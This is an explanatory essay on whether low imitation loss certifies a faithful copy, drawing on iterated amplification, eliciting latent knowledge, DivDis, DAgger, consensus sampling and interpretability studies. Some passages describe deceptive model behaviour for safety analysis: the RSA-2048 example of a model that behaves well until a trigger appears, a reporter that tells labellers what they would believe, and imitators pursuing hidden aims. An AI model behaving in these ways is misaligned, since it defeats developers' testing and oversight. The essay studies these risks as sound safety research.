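Wu, Lubana and colleagues asked in 2024 which of a teacher's mechanisms a student learns. They defined a mechanism as a pattern in how the outputs change, or stay the same, when one feature of the input changes, such as the background of a photograph. Students came closer to the teacher when they were also trained to match its internal representations or its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Neither method transferred the mechanisms perfectly, and both require access to more than the teacher's answers.

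Developers sometimes want a student to lack one of its teacher's abilities. Unlearning is further training meant to remove an ability, such as knowledge of a dangerous subject, from a trained model. Often it only suppresses the ability, and a little retraining brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a 2025 paper, uses models that have been through unlearning as teachers. In one experiment the teacher had learned English and Korean, and one of the two was then suppressed. In another, the teacher had some of its arithmetic suppressed. The students started from random weights and learned from the teacher's outputs on the same kind of data used to pretrain the teacher. When the researchers tried to retrain the missing ability, the students regained it more slowly than the teachers did.

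The teacher behaved as if it lacked the ability, though its weights still held most of what was needed to recover it. The student learned the teacher's behaviour without receiving those weights. This is an example of how two models with similar outputs can respond differently to further training. It also fits the evidence on subliminal learning, since a student with random starting weights is the kind least likely to pick up what its teacher's outputs don't express. A developer who started the student from the suppressed teacher's own weights would have less reason to expect that the ability wouldn't transfer.

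### People as targets

A human target poses a further problem because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. This inconsistency limits how well any imitator can score.

Suppose a person facing a certain choice picks A 70 per cent of the time and B otherwise, with no predictable pattern. A perfect imitator does the same. It matches the person's recorded answer in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of cases, which is also how often the person would match their own earlier answer. An imitator that always picks A matches in 70 per cent of cases, so it scores higher on agreement even though it is a worse copy of the person.

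The usual training loss does better, because it scores the probability that the imitator gave to the recorded answer. The perfect imitator's expected loss is

−0.7·log 0.7 − 0.3·log 0.3 = 0.61 nats,

and no imitator can beat that on average without further information. One that gives A a probability of 99 per cent has a loss of 1.39. But the floor of 0.61 is unknown in practice, since finding it would mean asking the person the same question many times without their remembering. A developer who sees a loss of 0.63 can't tell whether the imitator is slightly wrong or the person is slightly less predictable than expected. An imitator that puts A at 60 per cent has just that loss. After 240 recorded answers, it would still look better than the perfect imitator about one time in twenty.

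Pooling answers from many people gives more data but introduces another ambiguity. If 70 per cent of people always choose A and 30 per cent always choose B, and each person answers once, the records look exactly as they would if everybody chose A with a probability of 70 per cent. Imitators built on either account have the same loss, however many people take part. If each person answers twice, the first account predicts that everyone repeats their answer, while the second predicts that 58 per cent do. This disagreement would be true multiplicity, since neither noise nor a failed search causes it.

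In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model built to imitate people in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on written transcripts of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices. Each transcript contains one participant's successive choices, so the model can adapt to the individual, which deals with part of the pooling problem. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or altered its structure.

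Liu and Ding (2025) went further and replaced the task description with an instruction always to choose one particular option. Nearly any human participant would comply, but Centaur largely continued to predict the choices people had made under the original instructions. It could do this because the transcript still contained the participant's earlier choices, and patterns in those choices can predict the next one without any understanding of the task.

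The result shows that Centaur is not a faithful copy on such inputs, and that its success on ordinary transcripts was weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed. It may also be a case of multiplicity. In the transcripts, the instructions almost never conflict with the pattern of past choices, so a model that uses the instructions and one that relies on the pattern could plausibly fit them about equally well. Establishing this would require training a second imitator that matches Centaur's loss on the original experiments and also follows the instructions when they conflict with the pattern.

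## Does low imitation loss certify a faithful copy?

Liu and Ding could show that Centaur was not a faithful copy because they knew how people would respond to the altered instructions. Some proposals for safe advanced AI would use models that imitate people to answer questions nobody has asked those people. Developers would then have little evidence that the models were faithful besides a low imitation loss. The best-known of these proposals is iterated amplification, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed from about 2016.

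### Iterated amplification

Christiano wanted a system that is more capable than any person but still acts as a careful person would want. A model that copies a person stays within the range of familiar human behaviour, which makes it less dangerous but also limits its ability. Iterated amplification tries to get past that limit by alternating between two steps. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, giving them sub-questions and combining their answers. In the distillation step, a new model learns to produce the whole team's answer by itself. It then becomes the assistant in the next round:

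A(n+1) = Distill( Amplify(H, A(n)) ),

where H is the person and A(n) is the model after n rounds.

Suppose the person always consults three assistants and A(0) is useless. A(1) then imitates one person working alone. A(2) imitates a person with three A(1) assistants, which amounts to four people. A(3) imitates 13 people and A(4) imitates 40.

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes the ideal that this process is meant to approach. A man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The result is an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano named HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

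Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, examines a version of amplification that trains a model M only to imitate Amp(M), a person with access to M. Hubinger notes that M reaches HCH only in the limit where it predicts perfectly on all possible inputs, which would take unlimited data, model size and training time. Any real developer stops earlier, with a small loss on a finite set of questions. A developer who treats the result as HCH has to infer from the low loss that the copy is faithful.

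Even a loss of exactly zero may not determine which system M has become. In a comment on Christiano's post, the user cousin_it pointed out that the definition of HCH probably has many solutions. Suppose that Hugh responds to a certain question by putting the same question to the machine and repeating its answer. Whether the machine answers "yes" or "no", Hugh gives the same answer, so the machine has imitated him perfectly. Which answer the machine ends up giving depends on the one A(0) happened to give. A developer can avoid this problem by giving each copy of Hugh less time or fewer consultations than the one above it, so that every chain of questions ends. It is still difficult to show that M matches the resulting tree.

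### From low loss to fidelity

Let d(x) be the mismatch between the imitator and the target on an input x. A low imitation loss means that d(x) averages at most some small number ε over the training distribution. A faithful copy, for a given use, is one whose mismatch stays below a tolerance δ on every input that the use supplies. The case against inferring fidelity from low loss has five premises:

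1. The loss compares the imitator with the target only on sampled inputs.
2. Many different models reach about the same loss.
3. Those models behave differently on other inputs.
4. In use, the imitator will receive some of those other inputs.
5. Developers know of nothing else in the training procedure that selects the target's behaviour.

If all five are true, the imitator is only one of several models that could have reached the same score, so the score does not show that it is faithful, though it may be. Suppose 100 training runs reach the same loss and 90 of them produce faithful copies. A developer who picks one at random will probably get a faithful copy, but can't use the loss to tell whether it is one of the 90.

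The premise about sampled inputs is true by definition, though a sample can still support conclusions about unseen inputs from the same source. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on preventing rare but serious misbehaviour, works through a simple case. A model has behaved acceptably on n inputs and will now receive m more from the same source. If every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, then after n successes the rate p has the density (n + 1)·pⁿ. Averaging pᵐ over that density gives the probability of m further successes, so

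probability of at least one failure = m / (n + m + 1).

After a million successes, the chance of a failure is 0.004 per cent over the next 40 inputs and 50 per cent over the next million. Such a test is therefore reassuring only if the model will face far fewer inputs in use than in testing.

A low average loss also limits how often large mismatches occur when the mix of inputs in use differs somewhat from the mix in training. If no type of input is more than w times as common in use as in training, the mismatch exceeds δ on at most a share w·ε/δ of the inputs in use. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, that share is 1 per cent when the two mixes are the same (w = 1) and 20 per cent when w is 20. Once w reaches 100, the bound is 100 per cent and the loss guarantees nothing. If some inputs in use never occur in training, no finite w exists and the bound does not apply.

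There is good evidence that many image classifiers and small language models can reach the same loss, but the evidence is much weaker for the largest models. Many of Stanton and colleagues' student models, moreover, were poor copies because they had not reached a low loss. But the argument needs only two low-loss models, one faithful and one not, provided that training might return either. Hubinger gives a reason to expect this for amplification. Developers could add safety checks to the training itself or carry them out at intervals. The two procedures should have the same result given unlimited data, but they could produce quite different behaviour with finite data.

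Low-loss models differ elsewhere in some cases but not in others. BERT models with nearly the same MNLI score gave very different answers when McCoy and colleagues swapped subject and object, yet the larger Pythia models became more alike late in training, at least on common tokens. If all the low-loss models gave the same answer to some question, the imitator's answer would match the target's, as long as the model class could represent the target's behaviour exactly. A target that always gives the same answers has zero loss against itself, so it would be one of those low-loss models. However, a network may be unable to represent a person exactly, in which case all the networks could agree and be wrong. The language models that all failed on long sums illustrate this danger.

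Low loss is a good guide to a model's average performance in some uses, such as sorting next month's letters from the same customers, because the inputs are mostly familiar. Iterated amplification is a much less favourable case because each round gives the person better assistants, so the person can take on harder problems and will split them up in new ways. *Relaxed adversarial training* also points out that text a model meets in use often carries a later date than anything in its training data, a difference that is hard to remove.

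### What else might select the right copy?

The last premise is the easiest to dispute, because training does not select at random from the models with a low loss. Mészáros and colleagues' Transformers kept the a's and b's equal on impossible prompts far more often than a random model would, although nothing in the data required it. Hubinger, discussing a proposal based on reinforcement learning, accepts that researchers don't understand inductive biases very well, but considers it entirely possible that these biases will steer training away from models with the wrong aims. If training reliably produced faithful copies rather than unfaithful ones with the same loss, a low loss would be good evidence that a copy is faithful.

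How strongly a low loss indicates a faithful copy depends on numbers that nobody has measured for imitators of people. Suppose half of all runs produce a faithful copy, every faithful copy reaches a low loss, and one in five unfaithful copies does too. Then five out of six low-loss models are faithful, so testing the loss has raised the odds from even to five to one. A stricter loss threshold won't remove the remaining unfaithful copies if they score as well as the faithful ones, so the developer would need another kind of evidence to improve the odds further.

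Hubinger has also argued the pessimistic side, in a discussion about copying a person called Bob. He thinks that if a developer knows only that a model behaves much like Bob, the model probably has aims of its own that happen to produce Bob-like behaviour in training. He would not consider that model safe to amplify, but thinks one that really was trying to imitate an amplified Bob might be safe, if it was the right type of agent. His claim that the copy is probably unfaithful doesn't follow from the five premises. It needs a further premise about what training tends to produce, and the seed experiments provide no direct evidence for or against it.

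Christiano argues that harmful failures may be easier to find than this suggests. Training makes part of a network competent only by using that part on the training distribution, so a part that did nothing in training should be incapable of anything clever. If a model skilfully pursued the wrong goal in a new situation, it would therefore be using machinery that had already been active in training, where researchers could in principle examine it. This narrows the search considerably, though researchers would still have to understand the machinery well enough to see that it could serve another purpose.

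### The two reporters

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train the reporter on cases in which people can work out the answer from the footage, and two different reporters can fit those cases equally well.

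Two quite different reporters would do well. The direct translator puts into words what the predictor has represented about the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

| Situation | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows an empty stand | "No" | "No" | "No" |
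| Diamond stolen, thief has put a picture in front of the camera | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters have the same loss. They differ in the third case, where a truthful answer matters most and nobody watching the footage can tell which reporter is right.

More data of the same kind would not help and could do harm. If people unknowingly label 10 cases like the third in a set of 100,000, the human simulator matches every label while the direct translator misses 10. A developer who chose the reporter with the lower loss would wrongly pick the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered deliberately choosing an inductive bias by favouring simpler or faster reporters, but they could describe cases where each preference still led to the human simulator, for instance because translating the predictor's unfamiliar concepts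 took more computation than predicting a person's beliefs.

Of the two reporters, the human simulator more faithfully imitates the people who labelled the data. But the developers wanted to copy the answers those people would give if they had all the predictor's information. When people are fooled, the training labels don't contain those answers, so even a reporter that matched the labels perfectly would be the wrong one.

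### A tree of forty calls

A deviation that occurs once in a thousand answers may be tolerable when each answer stands alone. It matters more in amplification, where one final answer depends on many others. Take a tree in which a question leads to three sub-questions, each of those leads to three more, and so on for four levels. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 questions, each answered by one call to the imitator. If each call deviates from the target with probability q, independently of the others, then

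probability that some call deviates = 1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰.

The probability that at least one call deviates is 4 per cent for q = 0.1 per cent and 33 per cent for q = 1 per cent. It rises quickly with depth. A tree of eight levels has 3,280 calls, and even with q = 0.1 per cent, at least one call deviates in 96 per cent of such trees.

These percentages are upper limits on how often deviations change the final answer. If no call deviates, the tree gives the answer that the real people would have given. If one does, the change may be too small to matter, or the call above may not use it or may detect a problem. A changed answer isn't always worse, because the deviation may correct a mistake the person would have made. The ideal tree can also be wrong without any deviation, so the calculation gives no upper limit on how often the final answer is wrong.

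The share of trees with at least one deviating call is at most 40·q, or 4 per cent when q is 0.1 per cent, whether or not the deviations are independent. If they all fall in the same trees, the share could be as low as 0.1 per cent. The greater risk is that q is wrong, because the developer measured it on ordinary questions and the tree generates strange ones. If the 27 questions at the bottom are unfamiliar enough to raise their deviation rate to 5 per cent, and the deviations are independent, about 75 per cent of trees contain at least one.

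Christiano saw early on that amplification would multiply failures in this way and proposed having three agents discuss a question and then vote. If the group deviates only when at least two agents do, a 1 per cent deviation rate falls to about 0.03 per cent, and the share of 40-question trees affected falls from 33 to 1.2 per cent. These figures assume that the agents fail independently. But three copies of one imitator are likely to fail on the same questions, and earlier experiments found that even separately trained models share many of their errors. Voting also requires an answer on which the sound agents can agree.

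Repeated distillation can hide errors as well as multiply them. In round four, the developer compares A(4) with a person assisted by A(3), not with 40 real people. If A(1) learned to answer some question wrongly, the person may pass the mistake on, and each later model can then reproduce it with no loss. Hubinger mentions that developers could save human labour by letting the model answer some of the questions in the person's place, more often when it is confident. The imitator would then learn partly to match its own earlier judgement, so its confident errors would be the least likely to show up in the loss.

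### Does the copy have to be exact?

Because people's answers vary, it may seem unreasonable to insist that only one imitator can be a faithful copy. In his work on voting, Christiano assumes that a question may have a range of correct responses. On this view, a Rashomon set with many members is not a problem as long as all their answers fall within that range.

This is a good reason to stop using uniqueness as the standard, but it does not establish whether a given imitator stays within the range on questions where nobody has compared it with the person.

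Christiano also proposes a weaker standard than fidelity, which he calls acceptability. According to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, acceptability should be defined so that we would be satisfied with any model that does well on average and always behaves acceptably, and so that requiring acceptable behaviour does not make the original task much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest count as acceptable, but deceiving the user might not. An imitator could therefore differ from its target on thousands of questions and still behave acceptably.

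For many purposes, this is a more sensible aim than an exact copy, and a developer might be able to establish it by examining the model's internals or proving something about its behaviour. But low imitation loss doesn't establish it, because acceptability has to hold on every input. According to the essay, making acceptable behaviour part of the loss gives only an average guarantee, and only for inputs like those in training.

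Its most extreme example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, which nobody is known to have found. A model could behave well until its input contains the two primes, check them by multiplication, and then begin to misbehave. A tester who wanted to trigger this would first have to factor the number. If someone later published the factors, the model could encounter them in ordinary use. Such a model would have to be deliberately avoiding detection, and the example doesn't show that imitation training is likely to produce one. It does show that some failures could escape any search that has to produce the input that triggers them.

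A developer can even want an unfaithful copy. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers training an initially weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, in the hope of keeping the stronger model's performance without any misaligned aims. This is practical to try because distillation takes much less compute than the original training. But a low imitation loss can't confirm that the student lacks those aims, just as it can't confirm that a copy is faithful, because the aims may hardly affect the outputs used for training.

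### When single mistakes are cheap

Christiano argues that shifted inputs may not matter if developers keep training the model. He calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot do much harm, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. In such a setting, the imitator may answer new kinds of question badly for a while, but developers collect the correct answers and retrain it, and the errors become rarer before they do much harm.

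He states the goal as a limit on total losses. Let T be the number of decisions, k the number that pass before the model can learn from one of them, and ρ (rho) the most that a single decision can cost. The total shortfall, compared with a model that has the right aims, should be at most a constant times

ρ · k · √T.

With a constant of 1 and k = 100, the total loss over a million decisions could be up to 100,000·ρ, or an average of 0.1·ρ per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the average falls to 0.01·ρ. Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for gradient descent when the loss surface is convex (bowl-shaped). Neural networks have non-convex loss surfaces, so Christiano relies on a heuristic argument that they will behave similarly.

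Where these conditions hold, this is a strong answer to the five premises. The developer doesn't need to know in advance that the copy is faithful on new inputs, because those inputs soon become training inputs. The answer fails if one decision could destroy most of what the developer wants to protect, because ρ·k is then too large for the limit to be useful. Dividing a large task into small decisions doesn't necessarily lower the stakes, because an imitator with a mistaken belief may get many of them wrong in the same direction before anyone retrains it.

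Retraining also depends on somebody recognising the mistakes. Christiano acknowledges that a world of low-stakes decisions could still go badly wrong in thousands of small steps if people did not understand what their AI systems were doing. In the vault example, thieves could take one small diamond a day, so that no single theft matters, and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The people who label each day's footage would report that nothing is missing, and every round of retraining would reward the human simulator for agreeing with them.

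## How can disagreement among candidate imitators be found and used?

In the vault example, people who watch the footage can't tell that the diamond is gone. But a developer who had trained both reporters would see one answer "yes" and the other "no", and would know that at least one was wrong, which they couldn't learn from a single reporter.

The same comparison works for ordinary imitation. Suppose two imitators learn from an office clerk's past decisions on expense claims. The clerk approved every claim under £100 and refused every larger one. All the small claims had receipts and none of the large ones did. Imitator A approves claims under £100, while imitator B approves claims with receipts. Both match the clerk on every test claim. If someone then claims £40 without a receipt, A approves it and B refuses it. One of them must differ from the clerk on this claim, and the clerk's decision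 shows which.

Agreement is much weaker evidence. Both imitators approve a £40 claim for whisky if it comes with a receipt. If the clerk never pays for alcohol, and nobody has claimed for it before, both are wrong and comparing them does not reveal the error. Even the imitator that gets the claim without a receipt right may be wrong elsewhere, because the clerk may follow a third rule.

People vary in their answers, so two imitators that each sample an answer may differ by chance. Comparing their probabilities avoids this problem. If imitator A predicts a 90 per cent chance that the clerk will approve and imitator B predicts 50 per cent, at least one of them is off by 20 points or more, whatever the clerk's true approval rate is.

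### Training models to disagree

The simplest source of candidates is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. A developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, averages their probabilities, and treats a wide spread among them as a sign of uncertainty. The developer can compare the networks without knowing the correct answers, but the networks all have the same inductive bias. If training favours the simplest rule that fits, they may all learn it.

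Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train the candidates to differ. Their example is a set of photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand, so that a classifier can succeed by recognising either the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, has four steps:

1. Build one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which is a separate candidate.
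2. Train every head to label the training data correctly.
3. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled inputs from the new source.
4. Find the unlabelled inputs on which the heads differ most, get the correct labels for a few of them, and keep the head that does best.

Steps 2 and 3 minimise a single loss:

Σ label loss(i) + λ1 · Σ MI(i, j) + λ2 · Σ balance(i).

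MI(i, j) is the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j, which is zero when one head's answer does not help predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answers on the new inputs while relying on the same features. Penalising mutual information discourages this. If two heads each answer "cow" half the time, their mutual information is 0.69 nats whether they always agree or always disagree, and zero when they are independent and so agree on half the inputs. The balance term stops a head from answering "cow" for every input. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much each term counts.

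Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with an ordinary ensemble on photographs of birds. In the training set, every water bird appeared against water and every land bird against land. The table gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. All three methods used two candidates.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ensemble, then choosing a member with labels | 36.0% |
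| DivDis | 82.4% |

The labels barely helped the ensemble, presumably because both members relied on the background, so neither was a good choice. On tasks of this kind, DivDis with four labels from the new source did better than two retraining methods that used 128 labels.

It also reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. But on photographs of celebrities, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0 per cent, whereas an earlier method reached 81.1 per cent when researchers used group labels to tune its settings.

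To use DivDis on imitators, a developer would ask the target for the labels. The unlabelled inputs would also have to include cases where the possible rules give different answers. Ordinary expense claims would not help, since each one either has a receipt and is under £100 or has neither property. If no head has learned the clerk's rule, the developer can only use the labels to choose the best of the wrong heads.

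### Asking about situations the imitator creates

An imitator that acts, such as one that drives a car, partly determines its own future inputs. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, it sees views that a careful human driver never recorded, and may then make further mistakes.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews Ross and Bagnell's 2010 result on how an imitator's errors can accumulate. If the imitator errs in a share ε of the situations encountered by the demonstrator, whose actions it copies, it can make as many as T²·ε errors over a run of T steps. In the worst case, a single error puts the imitator in unfamiliar situations, where it errs at every remaining step. With ε at 0.1 per cent and T at 100, that gives an average of 4.9 errors per run, compared with 0.1 if each error had no further consequences.

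Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger (2011), short for "dataset aggregation", addresses this by collecting the demonstrator's answers for situations the imitator reaches. The developer first trains an imitator on the demonstrator's runs, then lets the imitator act and records the situations it reaches. The demonstrator says what they would have done in each one. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the imitator and repeats the process. Over several rounds, the training data come to resemble the situations the imitator encounters in use.

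DAgger can catch errors that a whole ensemble would share, because it asks the demonstrator even when all the candidates agree. But it needs many answers, and according to Cohen and colleagues, the number in its guarantee grows with the square of T. The theory also assumes that the developer can keep restarting the environment. This assumption is reasonable in a simulator but not for an imitator that deals with real clients, who may not come back after a bad experience.

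Menda and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2019. In their experiments, the demonstrator took over whenever an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough, and the resulting imitator was more robust. These experiments also used environments that restart.

### Acting only where likely models agree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for environments that never restart. It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps model n if

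w(n) ≥ α · ( w(1) + … + w(n) ),

where w(n) is the model's current probability and α is a small number that the developer sets. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious. The imitator then takes each action a with a probability equal to the lowest that any kept model gives it:

P(take a unaided) = min over kept models of P(a).

These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

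Suppose four models have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent, and α is 0.1. The imitator keeps the first two. The third falls just short because 8 is less than a tenth of 98, the combined probability of the first three. If one kept model predicts a left turn with 70 per cent probability and the other with 90 per cent, the imitator turns left unaided 70 per cent of the time, turns right unaided 10 per cent of the time, and asks for help the other 20 per cent. If either kept model is the true one, the imitator never takes an action unaided more often than the demonstrator would.

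Two of the theorems explain why this can work. Let w be the prior probability of the true model, |A| the number of possible actions, and θ(t) the probability of asking at step t. Then

P(the true model is kept at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w,

expected value of Σ θ(t)³ ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The sum covers infinitely many steps, so it can stay finite only if the imitator comes to ask rarely. The total number of questions may still grow without limit. If θ(t) were 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

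Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly stopped following the right pattern. There were 531,441 candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made an average of 487 queries per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the imitator made queries on roughly 4 per cent of requests.

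The theoretical limit is far too loose to predict how many questions the imitator will ask. With the same settings, and equal prior probabilities for all the candidates, it allows the sum of cubes to reach about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed the expected number of questions. The limit on harmful events is similarly loose. It guarantees that an event becomes arbitrarily unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the demonstrator, provided that the imitator keeps the true model throughout. But with two actions, a prior of 1 per cent on the true model and α at 0.01 per cent, the guarantee rules nothing out, even for a single step, unless the demonstrator has a probability below about e^(−170,000) of causing the event. The theorems show that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but only the small experiment suggests that it could take few enough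 questions to be practical.

All these guarantees assume that the true model is on the list. If one of the kept models is the demonstrator, any behaviour they all share is the demonstrator's, which is why their agreement counts as evidence. In theory the list could contain every computer program, but no computer could search it. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computational model will always differ somewhat from the real demonstrator, and suggest that a close approximation may be good enough. A developer could use an ensemble of neural networks in place of the kept models. But if none of the networks behaves like the person, they may all approve the whisky, and the imitator would not ask.

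### Consensus and voting

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, make the weaker assumption that at least s out of k models are safe, though nobody knows which. They focus on harmful output that inspection can't detect, such as a message hidden in an image. The method could plausibly extend to imitators if we count an answer as unsafe when the target would almost never give it.

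The algorithm picks one of the models at random and has it write an answer y. It then looks up the probability that every model gives to y, and accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the algorithm rejects the answer, it starts again, and after R rejections it abstains. Suppose three models, two of them safe, give an answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. The two lowest average 0.025 and all three average 0.15, so the algorithm accepts the answer one time in six. It always accepts an answer to which all three models give the same probability. With s = 1, it returns answers in proportion to the lowest probability that any model gives them, much as Cohen and colleagues' imitator does.

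Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. A larger R makes abstention rarer but raises this limit. Two models overlap by at least 20 per cent if the lower of their probabilities for each answer, summed over all answers, is at least 0.2. If the two safe models in the example overlap this much, the algorithm abstains with a probability of at most 0.9^R, which is 35 per cent for R = 10. Getting this bound below 1 per cent takes R = 44, and the risk could then be up to 44 times the safe models' average.

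In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it no longer abstained once R reached 4. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent. The test was easy because the source that hid the number gave its own pictures a probability of 1 and everything else zero. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that sometimes returns one of the rejected answers instead of abstaining.

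Long answers are a problem for this method because even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long text. Faithful imitators of one target should overlap more than unrelated models, but small mismatches on each word multiply over a long answer. The guarantee also gives little protection if too many models fail together. Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts designed to defeat safety training work on many language models at once. Imitators with shared pretraining could have a similar weakness.

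A majority vote is simpler and doesn't need probabilities. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tested one on a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy (a rule that gives the action for each situation) and trained 100 networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed. A program then computed every situation each network could reach and the probability of reaching it. Of the 100 networks, 82 completed the task with certainty and behaved identically throughout, although many ranked the importance of the inputs differently.

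Gross and colleagues tested five of these 82 networks on more jobs. The table shows each network's probability of completing all of them.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| C | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| E | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Average of the five | 100% | 87.5% | 42.3% | 4.6% |
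| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These networks are a very clean example of imitators that are indistinguishable on the original task but diverge on a new one. The vote did better than a random pick at six and seven jobs but worse at eight, where it always failed and network B sometimes succeeded. Gross and colleagues also found that a planner free to use any action chosen by at least one of the five networks could complete all ten jobs. The right actions were therefore among those the networks chose, but finding them required an exact model of the taxi's world. Five policies on one toy task are weak support for the general claim that such ensembles are more robust.

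### Looking inside the models

Examining how each candidate works might show which one is faithful without any new answers from the target. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained DivDis on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, where a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. A heat map of a single training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the task was to recognise vehicles could choose the right head.

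Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the algorithm a network carries out and the parts of the network that carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual standards pick out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs.

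Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts whose internal states responded to interventions as each algorithm's would. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

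When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects this multiplicity to disappear at scale should show why.

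These explanations all describe one fixed network, so this ambiguity differs from having many well-fit models, but it has a similar source. A circuit that reproduces a network's outputs on a set of inputs is an imitator of that network, with zero imitation loss on those inputs. Several circuits can reproduce the same outputs and still imply different behaviour on other inputs.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. That is enough for someone choosing between the clerk's imitators, as long as every valid explanation gives the same prediction for the £40 claim. Understanding what the model is really doing requires stricter criteria. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise argues that a valid interpretation must match a network's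 internal states to an algorithm, but that other theoretical frameworks are needed to complement this matching.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested pretrained language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that combine two facts, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba to reach the answer "Scar". Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba". In most cases, the model then preferred the simpler question's answer to the original one, while changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

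Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. A researcher who had found only one of them might have taken it for the mechanism. The result concerns small groups of neurons, not complete circuits, but it suggests that the ambiguity also occurs outside toy networks.

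Another experiment by Yavuz shows that an explanation can pass the usual checks and still mislead. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. The preference depended on those neurons, but the experiment gave no sign that they held information about the particular city.

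### Building the explanation into training

The company Guide Labs responds to this ambiguity by restricting which models training can produce. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Before the output layer, they inserted a component that represents the text in terms of a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can recognise. The score for each possible token y is then exactly

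score(y) = Σ contribution of concept c to y + remainder(y).

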